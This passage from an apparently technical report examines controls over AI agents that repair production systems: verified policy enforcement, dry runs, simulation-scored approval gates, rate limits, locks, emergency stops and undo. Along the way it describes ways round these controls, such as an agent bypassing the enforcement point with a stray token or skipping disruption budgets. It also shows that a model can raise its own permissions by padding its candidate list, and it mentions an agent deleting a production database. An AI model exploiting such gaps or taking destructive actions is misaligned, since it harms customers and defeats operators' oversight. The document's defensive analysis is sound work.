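(*p*₁ or *p*₂ or …) and (*r*₁ and *r*₂ and …) and not (*f*₁ or *f*₂ or …) and no rule produced an error.

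Sankar and colleagues defined each rule's meaning in temporal logic, separately from the evaluator's code, and proved that the evaluator's decision matches that meaning for every possible history. A bug in the evaluator therefore can't let a forbidden call through. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that adding a permissive rule to a policy never cancels an existing denial and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. Tether's users can also state something that must never happen and have Lean check that no sequence of actions of any length can cause it. For the restart policy, an engineer would want a proof that no ten-minute window contains three permitted restarts.

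All these proofs depend on three conditions that they don't establish. Every consequential call has to pass through the enforcement point, which an agent with a stray token can bypass. The facts must be true, and the policy must match what the company wanted.

Suppose the inventory wrongly lists the orders database as stateless. When the agent asks to restart it, the request meets every condition in the policy, so the enforcement point correctly permits a restart that interrupts customers' payments. Sankar and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed runs that a language model had marked as violations. In some of these runs, a simulated confirmation screen had wrongly recorded the customer's consent, and LeanGuard relied on that record.

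Mislabelling is common enough to plan for, at least when a model assigns the labels. In a technical test within *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label what tools could do, such as delete something or spend money, from their names and descriptions. Yan then simulated a rule against each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels across runs. The test set was deliberately hard, so ordinary error rates are probably lower. For a few hundred production services, people can check the labels that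 matter most, starting with "stateless".

A proof also doesn't establish whether a policy is practical. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models from 2026, the largest with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On customer-service tasks, agents without a guard carried out at least 33 forbidden calls. With LeanGuard they carried out none, and task success barely changed, at 72.7% without it and 70.9% with it when denials were explained. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks, a policy that allowed almost no changes to records cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of DTap, where harmless tasks rarely need to change anything, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%. The verified program was the same in all of these tests, and the results differed because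 some policies suited the work better than others.

### Translating written instructions into Cedar

Most companies already have rules written in prose in their runbooks and agents' prompts. Mondl and colleagues, who work for the security company Sondera, tested whether a model can turn such text into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and a policy document. Cedar's checker then looked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never have any effect. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked whether the rules matched the original text. If either check found a problem, Gemini 3 Pro received the feedback and tried again.

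Another research team had written the test policy, which had 88 rules for agents that handle medical records, and had coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from that team's experiment through their own Cedar rules, along with some extra constraints that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from the other team's software. In runs designed to provoke violations, the rules blocked every run that tried to change a record. But in ordinary tasks, they also blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that tried to change a record.

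The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate which patient it means and to get confirmation before changing a record. The recorded agents may really have skipped these steps. A live agent might have responded to the denial by asking for confirmation and then finished the job, but a recorded one can't respond. So the experiment shows that automatic translation covers more of a written policy than 23 hand-coded rules do, but not that the rules can separate bad changes from good ones. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers faced with overly narrow rules tend to switch the protection off.

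Palumbo and colleagues also use a model for translation and say that this step carries no guarantee. They check that each written requirement has a matching rule, and vice versa. Some sentences are too vague for any translator to turn into a rule. If a runbook says to restart a service that "looks unhealthy", the model has to invent a measurement, and an engineer should choose that measurement instead. The three calls in the table would be a good test of a translated policy, since the engineer can work out the right answers before reading any Cedar.

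### Policies written by users

Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. It attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

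Participants who set rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything case by case and 54% in the group with the model. After adjustment, the gap between the rule-setting and case-by-case groups was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-setting and model groups was 14.5 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

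The rules they chose explain this, because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which puts the decision off until the agent acts. When asked, participants approved two thirds of the excessive actions, and these approvals account for 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause, because this group answered about 11 questions each, compared with 18 in the first group. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

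Late in recruitment, Yan added participants only to the rule-setting group, so the assignment was not fully random. The tasks were also unlike operations work, and an on-call engineer may be more willing than a consumer to write a rule such as "never delete a volume". But a team can make the same mistake by marking every production action "ask", which leaves whoever is on call at night to make the decisions the team avoided.

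### Fixed rules and model-based classifiers

A company can also have a second model judge whether each proposed action complies with a written policy, without having to formalise the policy. Kamath and colleagues compared one such classifier, DynaGuard, with AgentSpec's fixed rules and their own Agent-C on customer-service tasks. With open-weight models as agents, average compliance was 37.79% without a guardrail, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

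The classifier also hindered agents more. On the retail tasks with the model Qwen3-32B, agents completed 25.52% of tasks properly with no guardrail, 9.57% with DynaGuard, 37.39% with AgentSpec and 53.31% with Agent-C. In one failure under DynaGuard, the agent opened a customer's order and disclosed its details before checking who was asking. An explicit rule requiring the identity check first catches this every time. However, Kamath and colleagues built one of the systems compared, the policies they used suit fixed rules well, and the models date from 2025.

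Classifiers are stronger where nobody has written a rule. In the study of user-authored policies, the reviewing model received the user's request along with each proposed action. It sent all seven excessive actions to the participant, but only three of the eleven necessary ones. A fixed rule would work poorly here, because whether buying travel insurance is excessive depends on what the user asked for. This was a single set of 18 decisions, so it shows that a model can make such judgments, but not how often it gets them right.

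Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge runs in which LeanGuard had already approved every call, and it flagged 88 of them. Their audit found that some involved requirements that nobody had turned into a Lean rule. In others the judge was wrong. For instance, it objected to 18 phone roaming activations that the runtime had allowed because the customer's line was abroad.

An engineer can combine fixed rules with a classifier if the classifier can only hold or deny calls that the rules permit. The classifier might then stop a third restart of a service whose logs point to a full disk, even if ten minutes had passed and the restart policy would permit it. It could never authorise a volume deletion that the rules forbid, however persuasive the agent's reasons. Its false alarms would still delay good repairs, so the engineer should first run it on calls from past incidents and count how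 many successful repairs it would have held.

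## Predicting an action's effects before it runs

The restart policy permits a restart when certain conditions hold at that moment, such as an open incident. It does not predict the restart's effects, such as whether the remaining copies of checkout can carry the traffic while the others come back up. Dry runs and simulations are two common ways to predict effects like these. In a dry run, the infrastructure reports what a request would change without making the change. In a simulation, software tries the action on a replica or model of the live system and measures what happens.

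### What a dry run reports

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs services across a cluster of machines. It runs each service as a set of pods, each roughly one running copy of the service. It also keeps a record of what should be running. An agent changes a service by sending a request that edits this record. Programs called controllers then start and stop pods until the cluster matches the record.

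According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, a client can add the setting `dryRun=All` to such a request. The server then checks the sender's permissions, fills in default values, merges the edit with the existing record and applies any extra checks the company has installed, but it saves nothing. It returns the record it would have saved, or the error the real request would have caused. A few generated details, such as random names, timestamps and network addresses, will probably differ in the real request.

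A dry run can fail even though the action itself is fine. Some add-on checks have side effects, which a dry run must not trigger. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the dry-run feature, therefore calls for rejecting any dry run that would reach an add-on check that hasn't declared support for it. An enforcement point that treats every failed dry run as a veto would block some good repairs.

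Kubernetes also requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so the read-only agents described earlier cannot preview a repair unless they are also allowed to carry it out. A company could instead have the enforcement point make the dry run with its own credential and pass the result to the agent.

Some commands also offer a weaker preview that is still called a dry run. For example, operators use `kubectl drain` to clear the pods off a machine before maintenance, and Kubernetes' documentation page *kubectl drain* lists two kinds of dry run. The "server" kind sends the request through the checks above, while the "client" kind only prints what the command would have sent, so the agent learns nothing about how the cluster would respond.

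HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files. According to *terraform plan command*, the `plan` command reads the current state of the real resources, compares it with the files and lists the changes needed to make them match. The list distinguishes updating a resource from replacing it, so it would reveal that switching a virtual machine to "spot" replaces the machine. The `-refresh=false` option speeds up planning by skipping the check of the real resources, but the plan then ignores any changes made outside Terraform. This makes it a bad shortcut during an outage, when somebody may have made such changes while trying to restore service.

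Google requires every system or API meant for agents to accept `dry_run=true`. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that this lets the agent, the safety software and any human reviewer see the likely outcome and blast radius before production changes. Google's service for carrying out agents' mitigations also does a dry run before executing any plan. How much a dry run helps depends on what the reply contains. At PocketOS, "volume will be deleted" would only have repeated the agent's request, whereas a reply that named the production database and its backups would have given the agent a reason to stop.

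### What a dry run leaves out

A dry run stops before anything happens in the running system. According to the documentation for Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, a dry run triggers no controllers, starts no pods, contacts no outside systems, and doesn't check whether new pods are ready for traffic. Suppose an agent wants to return the checkout service to last week's version, but someone has deleted the stored copy of that version. The dry run can succeed because it never tries to fetch the copy, while the real rollback would create pods that never start.

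A successful dry run also does not mean that the action will help. In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) tested repairs on a small Kubernetes cluster after a faulty version of a service had been released. The standard autoscaler, which adds copies of a busy service, either added copies of the faulty version or did not react. A request for more copies would have passed a dry run.

The reply also contains little information about load. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a site, which means taking it out of the load balancer so that its users go elsewhere. This is low-risk on an ordinary day but may be high-risk at a regional peak, when the other sites have little spare capacity. The edit is the same in both cases, so a dry run that reports only the edit will give the same result. Google therefore assesses risk separately, using the time of day, current deployments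 and other open incidents, and checks the available capacity before a drain.

Dependencies between services cause similar trouble. Habibi and Leon-Garcia point out that moving a pod off a crowded machine may do harm if the pod had a warm cache, a store of recent answers kept in memory. The new pod starts with an empty cache, so it passes far more requests to the database behind it, which does not appear in the edited record.

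Even an accurate preview can go out of date. HashiCorp warns that other changes to the system may alter a plan's final effect, and advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. In October 2025, a stale check led to a large outage at AWS, in ordinary automation with no AI agent involved. Several copies of a program were updating DNS records, which tell computers the network address behind a name. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one slow copy applied an old plan after its check of that plan had gone out of date. A second copy then deleted the old plan while it was in use, which removed every address for the database service DynamoDB in one region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the event lasted from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, including later faults in other services.

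Kubernetes can partly guard against changes made between the preview and the execution. Every record carries a version, and an update can include the version its sender read. If the record has changed since then, the server rejects the update with a conflict error. This check covers only that record, so it won't detect that traffic has doubled or that a deployment has just begun on a neighbouring service.

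Before acting, Habibi and Leon-Garcia's system, Arbiter, checks whether the live cluster has enough resources left, whether other repairs are in progress, and whether removing a pod would break the service's disruption budget, which limits how many copies may be down at once. These checks use fixed limits and take little time. An agent with unrestricted command-line access could easily bypass them, though, since `kubectl drain` has an option that skips the disruption budget. Arbiter's typed actions don't give the agent that option.

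### Trying the repair on a replica

Engineers can test a repair's effects by first running it on a copy of the system, called a digital twin. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), which deals with security incidents, software takes snapshots of the affected parts of a cloud system, starts them in a private cloud and carries out the proposed recovery there. Because the commands really run, problems such as a missing file or a broken script show up. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), also about security, uses a twin of the network to catch mistakes such as cutting off the only working DNS server. Like a staging environment, however, a twin reveals load problems only if something generates realistic traffic for it.

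Calculating an action's effects can be faster than testing it on a full copy of the system. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes SWARM, which does this for data-centre networks without a language model. It handles faults such as a link that corrupts packets. The cloud provider's usual rule was to switch off such a link if enough others remained. In one example, the faulty link lost about one packet in 100,000. With the link left on, the slowest 1% of connections got at most 14.2 megabits per second. Switching it off crowded the other links and cut this to 3.6.

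Operators supply SWARM with a list of possible mitigations for each type of failure, which can include doing nothing, and SWARM estimates how each would affect every connection in the data centre. The traffic that will arrive while the mitigation is in place is not known in advance, so SWARM tests each option against 32 random traffic patterns, with 1,000 random routings of each. For the most common type of failure, it chose to do nothing in more than 35% of cases. Its choices were within 9% of the best option in the common scenarios and within 29% in harder ones. For a network of 16,000 servers, it took up to five minutes. According to the provider's data, a mitigation had to be in place within five minutes of locating the fault, so SWARM may use all the available time on a network of that size.

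Namyar and colleagues could simplify their model because they only needed to rank the options. A simulator that overestimates every option's harm by a third still ranks them correctly. But whether the best option is safe enough to run without asking anyone depends on how much harm it would do, so the size of the error matters for that decision.

### How GuardedAct scores a repair

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, use a simulator to make that decision for repairs proposed by a language model. Their system, GuardedAct, starts with a diagnosis, a map of service dependencies and recent measurements. The model proposes a ranked list of typed actions of five kinds: restart, drain, traffic shift, rate limit (a cap on how many requests a service accepts) and configuration rollback.

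GuardedAct then tries each action on a replica made of stubs, small stand-ins for the real services. The stubs replay the last five minutes of measurements, and the simulator follows the action's effects through the dependency map for 60 simulated seconds. From this it calculates the blast radius:

*B* = sum of *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*) over every service *s* within three steps of the target

Here *w*(*s*) is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s*) is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. A service is degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before the action, or if its error rate has risen by more than five percentage points. If restarting checkout degrades a payment service of weight 1.0 for 42 of the 60 seconds and an email service of weight 0.2 for the whole minute, then *B* = 1.0 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.9.

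*B* is a sensible measure of short disturbances to busy services, but a poor measure of other harm. A service that fails completely counts the same as one whose errors rise by six points. A billing job that runs once a night has almost no weight. Lost data doesn't count unless it causes slow or failed requests within the minute, so deleting a backup would have a *B* of zero. GuardedAct has no delete action, and adding one would require another measure.

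The second ingredient is reversibility, *r*, from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues set one value for each kind of action after labelling 30 past recoveries by hand. GuardedAct combines the two into a "rollback confidence":

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions in the current incident. If *RC* is at least 0.6, GuardedAct runs the action automatically. Otherwise it asks a person. The multiplication makes sense, because an action that nobody can undo matters little if it does no harm, and a harmful one matters less if someone can undo it quickly. Rearranging the formula gives the largest blast radius at which each kind of action still runs automatically:

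| Action | *r* | Runs automatically if *B* is |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | any size |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | up to 73% of *B*max |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | up to 57% of *B*max |
| Drain | 0.20 | up to 50% of *B*max |
| Restart | 0.10 | up to 44% of *B*max |

The first row shows a serious weakness, because a configuration rollback can never score below 0.90 and so runs however much damage the simulator predicts. Its high *r* reflects how easily an engineer can usually put the newer configuration back, but that depends on the case, and a fixed value for each kind of action can't account for what has changed since the earlier configuration. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this problem for software versions. If dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove security patches made since. They prefer to switch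 off only the faulty feature.

### Scores that depend on the alternatives

Suppose the model proposes two repairs for checkout: the restart, with *B* = 0.9, and a rate limit, with *B* = 0.3. The restart has the larger blast radius, so *B*max is 0.9. The restart scores 1 − (0.9 / 0.9) × 0.90 = 0.10. The rate limit scores 1 − (0.3 / 0.9) × 0.55, or about 0.82, and only the rate limit runs automatically. The other rows change one thing at a time.

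| Candidates | Restart | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restart *B* = 0.9, rate limit *B* = 0.3 | 0.10, ask a person | 0.82, run |
| Restart *B* = 1.8, rate limit *B* = 0.6 | 0.10, ask a person | 0.82, run |
| Rate limit alone, *B* = 0.3 | not proposed | 0.45, ask a person |
| Rate limit alone, *B* = 0.01 | not proposed | 0.45, ask a person |

In the second row the simulator predicts twice as much damage from both actions, and neither decision changes. Dividing by *B*max cancels the doubling. In the last two rows the rate limit is its own maximum, so the ratio is always 1 and the score is just *r*. GuardedAct then wakes the operator for a repair with almost no predicted effect. (If the prediction is exactly zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the paper does not define the result.)

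The score therefore measures how an action compares with the alternatives, but what matters is how much harm it might do. If every available repair is dangerous, the least dangerous may run without anyone's consent.

It also gives the model some control over its own permissions, since the model writes the list of candidates. The rate limit needs approval if the model proposes it alone, but the same rate limit runs automatically if the model adds a reckless restart to the list. This can happen without the model intending it, because a model that habitually lists five options will get more freedom than one that lists only its best idea. Cai and colleagues define *B*max over the "current incident window", so a reckless proposal from several minutes earlier might still be raising the scores.

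A fixed limit on *B* would solve most of this. Cai and colleagues' GuardedAct already labels each action low, medium or high risk by comparing its *B* with those from 50 past incidents, but its decision formula ignores the label. A company could require a "low" label as well as a passing score, which would stop a configuration rollback with a large predicted blast radius and might catch the doubled values in the second row. The company should also replace *B*max with a constant, or a harmless repair proposed alone would still need approval. *SENTINEL-RL* has a simpler absolute rule, which is that a person must authorise every countermeasure the system classes as irreversible. That rule's decisions are easy to predict, but applied to services it would probably send every restart to a person, even when the service is stateless and nobody would notice.

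### GuardedAct's 500 trials

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a social-network application built for research, running in 30 pods. They introduced five faults, 100 times each: an overloaded processor, a slow downstream service, a memory leak, an invalid rate limit and an unreliable network link. They tested three other methods on the same faults. The first ran the model's repair immediately. The second followed a hand-written runbook with one fixed action for each fault. The third used the same model and typed actions as GuardedAct but without simulation.

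| | Model acting directly | Fixed runbook | Typed actions only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks after a failed repair | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

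GuardedAct reduced collateral damage by about 20 percentage points compared with the model acting directly. Typed actions account for more than half of that reduction, and they need no simulator. The worst damage occurred in the memory leak case, where the model acting directly tended to restart a service, which disturbed three others downstream. Simulation took an average of 8.2 seconds per action, a short delay worth accepting if it prevents a second outage.

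The recovery figures are harder to interpret because Cai and colleagues do not explain how they counted trials in which GuardedAct escalated an action to a person. If each trial involved one action, 65% of the trials ran automatically. Even if all of those recovered, at least another 22% of the trials must have recovered after escalation, either because somebody made the repair or because the researchers assumed that somebody did. Alternatively, GuardedAct may have escalated its first choice and then run a lower-ranked action automatically, since the paper counts escalated actions rather than escalated trials.

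The decisions were probably not made by a real operator. GuardedAct's mean recovery time was less than two seconds longer than that of the model acting directly, though a third of its actions supposedly waited for a decision. An engineer woken at night would need more than a minute to read the alert, so the mean probably leaves out human decision time. GuardedAct also had help that the other methods did not, so 87.4% should not be read as the rate at which it repairs faults unaided.

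Handing work to people explains only part of the drop in collateral damage. Escalating a random 35% of the typed actions would have cut the rate from 14.2% to about 9.2%, even if people had handled all of them without damage. With GuardedAct the rate fell to 5.2%, which suggests that the simulation and score picked out the more dangerous actions. The rollback figure is less impressive because the gate favours actions that are easy to undo and sends many of the others to a person.

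Cai and colleagues also varied the threshold. At 0.3, GuardedAct sent 5% of actions to a person, recovery was 94% and the "harm rate" was 12%. At 0.9, it sent 80% to a person, recovery fell to 65% and the harm rate was below 2%. They recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70, where the harm rate stays below 4%. As the threshold rises across that range, recovery falls from 90% to 82% and the share of actions sent to a person rises from 28% to 50%. They don't define the harm rate, but it can't be the collateral damage in the table, which was 5.2% at a threshold of 0.6.

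Removing the gate altogether produced a result that is difficult to reconcile with these. Recovery dropped by 14 to 20 points, which Cai and colleagues attribute to risky actions running unchecked. But lowering the threshold to 0.3 also let more actions run unchecked, and recovery rose. Only 5% of actions still went to a person at that threshold, too few to explain such a large drop. The drop would also put recovery without the gate at about 67% to 73%, below the 78% for typed actions with no gate and no simulation. The trade-off between damage and escalation is plausible, but these numbers are a weak basis for choosing a threshold on another system.

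The paper appeared in September 2026, but its trials used a model at the level of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. A current model may propose fewer bad repairs, so the gate would have fewer to catch. The test application is also small, and its dependency map is complete. A large company's map usually has gaps, and a missing connection makes *B* too small. Cai and colleagues did not compare the predicted blast radius with the damage that followed, so the trials don't show how accurate the simulator was. A company could make that comparison on its own past repairs before using any score to authorise an action.

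GuardedAct was also told which service was at fault. If the diagnosis is wrong, the simulator may correctly predict that limiting traffic to a healthy, little-used service will disturb nobody. GuardedAct can then apply the limit automatically while the real fault continues.

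## Limits, undo and emergency stops during execution

An approved action can still go wrong. A command may hang, someone else may change the same service, or the diagnosis behind the repair may be wrong. Controls that work during execution limit the damage and, where possible, reverse it.

### One repair through Google's Actuation Agent

At Google, an agent called AI Operator investigates alerts and chooses mitigations from the registry described earlier. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how a separate service, the Actuation Agent, carries out these mitigations. If AI Operator decides to drain a site where requests are failing, the Actuation Agent shows it only the tools that suit the situation. AI Operator then submits an `EvaluateAction` request for the tool that drains traffic, and the Actuation Agent fills in the remaining parameters to complete the plan.

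Before executing an action, the Actuation Agent does a dry run, confirms that the action targets an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. The last check matters when one fault sets off two alerts, because two agents might each decide to drain a different site. Either drain would be safe alone, but together they could overload the remaining sites. If the risk looks unusually high, the Actuation Agent sends the plan to a person for approval.

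AI Operator then executes the plan and polls the infrastructure to check whether the drain succeeded. A successful drain means only that the traffic has moved, so AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and starts a new investigation if it doesn't.

Operators can also use emergency controls, called the "Red Button", to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' permission to act without approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often the checks stopped a harmful action or operators used the Red Button.

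### Limits on speed and capacity

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, which limits the damage an agent stuck in a loop can do. The restart policy described earlier allows two restarts in ten minutes. If that limit applies to each service separately, an agent could still restart 200 healthy services once each when broken monitoring makes them look faulty. Global rate limits would catch this, and Google enforces them for both people and agents.

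Google also requires circuit breakers for its agents. A circuit breaker typically blocks further actions after too many fail, until someone resets it. It can stop a bad repair that repeats slowly enough to stay within the rate limit, such as a useless restart every six minutes all night.

Staged execution applies a change to a few copies of a service and checks the result before continuing. This limits the damage from an action that looked correct in advance, such as a rollback to a version that no longer starts. If an agent tries that rollback on four of a checkout service's forty copies, the other thirty-six keep serving customers. However, ten batches with a two-minute check after each take at least 20 minutes, which is too long if checkout is completely down. Larger batches make sense in that case because a bad change can do less further harm.

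After a human mistake in 2017, Amazon made one of its tools remove servers more slowly and prevented it from reducing capacity below a set minimum. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the company was investigating a slow billing process for S3, its storage service, on the morning of 28 February. An authorised member of the S3 team, following an established runbook, ran a command to remove a few servers, but one of the inputs was wrong and the command removed more than intended.

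Those servers supported the index, which records where every stored object in the region is, and the system that allocates space for new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, so returning the servers would not have undone the mistake. AWS had not completely restarted either system in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much that the restarts took longer than expected. The command ran at 9:37 a.m., and S3 was not back to normal until 1:54 p.m.

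Permissions would not have prevented this, because the engineer was allowed to run the command. AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. The minimum applies regardless of who made the request or why, so it would work equally well against an agent that picked the wrong servers.

Ordinary automation removed too much capacity during the AWS outage of October 2025. After the DNS fault described earlier, some load balancers began using new servers before their network settings had arrived. Health checks alternately failed and passed, and the automation kept taking working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, which restored the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors. AWS then said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove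 in this way.

### Locks

A capacity floor can fail if two agents check it at the same time. Suppose a checkout service has 40 copies and a floor of 30. Both agents count 40, each removes 10, and 20 are left. A lock prevents this by letting only one agent change the service at a time.

The agent has to take the lock before it counts the copies. If it locks only the removal, the count may be out of date by the time it removes a copy. The stale check in the AWS DNS outage had a similar cause. According to AWS, each update was a transaction, which protected it from a simultaneous update to the same address, but each program checked its plan only once, before starting on a long list of addresses.

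Locks can also prolong an incident. If an agent crashes while holding one, nobody else can repair the service, so locks usually expire after a while. A slow agent may then keep working after its lock has expired. To prevent this, the service can number each lock, raise the number each time the lock passes to a new holder, and reject requests that carry an old number. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds a scheduler that considers urgency when several agents want the same lock. During an incident, this should put the operator's repair ahead of routine background work.

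### Undoing a failed repair before trying another

An agent's first repair often fails, and if it makes the service worse, the next repair has more to fix. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that undoes a failed repair before trying another. The system has four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, the mitigation agent makes changes, and the undo agent reverses them.

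Stratus measures the severity of an incident as

*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × breaches of service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights are positive, and *μ* is infinite if the whole system is down. It records the state before a repair, runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is the same or lower, it keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

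The paper calls the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression, which means that after every completed or undone attempt, severity is no higher than when Stratus detected the incident. The proof is that Stratus keeps an attempt only if severity did not rise, and undoing an attempt returns the system to its earlier severity.

The guarantee assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, each attempt has a limited number of commands, and undo restores the earlier state exactly. The proof also assumes that the system does not change while agents are only reading it. In a real incident the original fault can spread, or an engineer can deploy something, and severity then rises whatever the agents do.

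Users may also suffer during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30 before undo returns it to 15. The paper calls the values in between "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but customers would notice the effects. The severity score can also miss harm. Deleting a table that nobody queries until the end of the month triggers no alert, so the commit rule alone would keep the deletion.

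Stratus tries to prevent that kind of loss by requiring an undo for every action. It rejects a destructive action or replaces it with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. For each change, it puts the affected object and its previous state on top of a stack. If the agent edits a service twice and then deletes a pod, the undo agent restores the pod first, then reverses the second edit and finally the first. This suits Kubernetes because its controllers change the cluster to match a restored record.

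Chen and colleagues tested Stratus on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that introduce faults into emulated cloud systems. The results below are for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The last row shows the best result in the paper for another agent using GPT-4o.

| | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
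| Stratus, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt did, while retrying with undo solved seven more. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the failed pods made the fault disappear, because the program that injected faults did not recognise the new pods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting pods may not fix real faults, such as a bad configuration.

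The tests are small, and the 69.2% came from the setting that makes the model's output least random. At four settings with more randomness, Stratus solved between 33% and 56% of the AIOpsLab problems. With two other 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, it solved 23.1%. Current models may need fewer attempts. Undo would then matter less to the success rate, but it would still protect users from failed attempts.

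Retrying also takes time. Stratus averaged about 14 minutes per problem on AIOpsLab and 29 minutes on ITBench. It retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times in more than 30%. On a live service, each failed attempt can make things worse for users until the undo finishes, so a company would probably want to allow far fewer retries than Stratus's limit of nine.

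### What undo cannot restore

Few research systems can undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Some of those systems only correct an agent's own stored facts, so even fewer can reverse effects on the outside world.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or person doing the recovery must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The second condition was not met at PocketOS, where a copy of the data existed but Crane could not restore it without Railway. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, software must confirm that it has saved the earlier state before an action can count as reversible on that basis.

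Restoring even a complete backup can destroy useful work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a legitimate change to the same file. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the later change. A merge that compared the versions kept the later change if it was in a separate paragraph, but left the conflict unresolved if the two edits overlapped. In a database test, dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added afterwards. The database then looked almost exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have missed the loss.

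Their work also shows how hard it is to agree on what is reversible. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. A company can settle both questions much more easily for its own systems than for tools in general.

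After a faulty software release, an agent can switch off only the faulty feature and keep later work if programmers have already built a setting for this, called a feature flag. If new discount code breaks checkout, the agent can switch off discounts, but that doesn't correct orders that already have the wrong price. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also propose having AI write small patches during an incident. A patch also keeps later work, but it puts new code into production when there is little time to test it.

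Deleted data needs a copy that the agent cannot reach. With delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour wait, the system hides the data at once and destroys it later. This helps if somebody notices in time and the agent cannot skip the wait. The hidden data still takes up space, so an agent repairing a full disk may have to move files elsewhere, as Stratus does.

Backups should be in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot access. A backup is older than the data it replaces, so going back to a nightly one can lose up to a day of orders. Writing the backup over the live database would also erase orders placed since the accident. Engineers can often keep those newer orders by restoring the backup into a second database and copying only the missing records into the live one.

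Some actions cannot be undone by restoring an earlier state. For example, a recipient may remember a message even after the sender deletes it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes pairing each step of a task with a compensating action, such as a refund for a duplicate charge. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps already taken. Actions that cannot be compensated need explicit authorisation in the policy.

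A compensating action may come too late. For example, a customer might miss a rent payment before a refund arrives. The action may also depend on a service that is down. If a second agent has already acted on the first one's result, the compensation has to account for both agents' actions.

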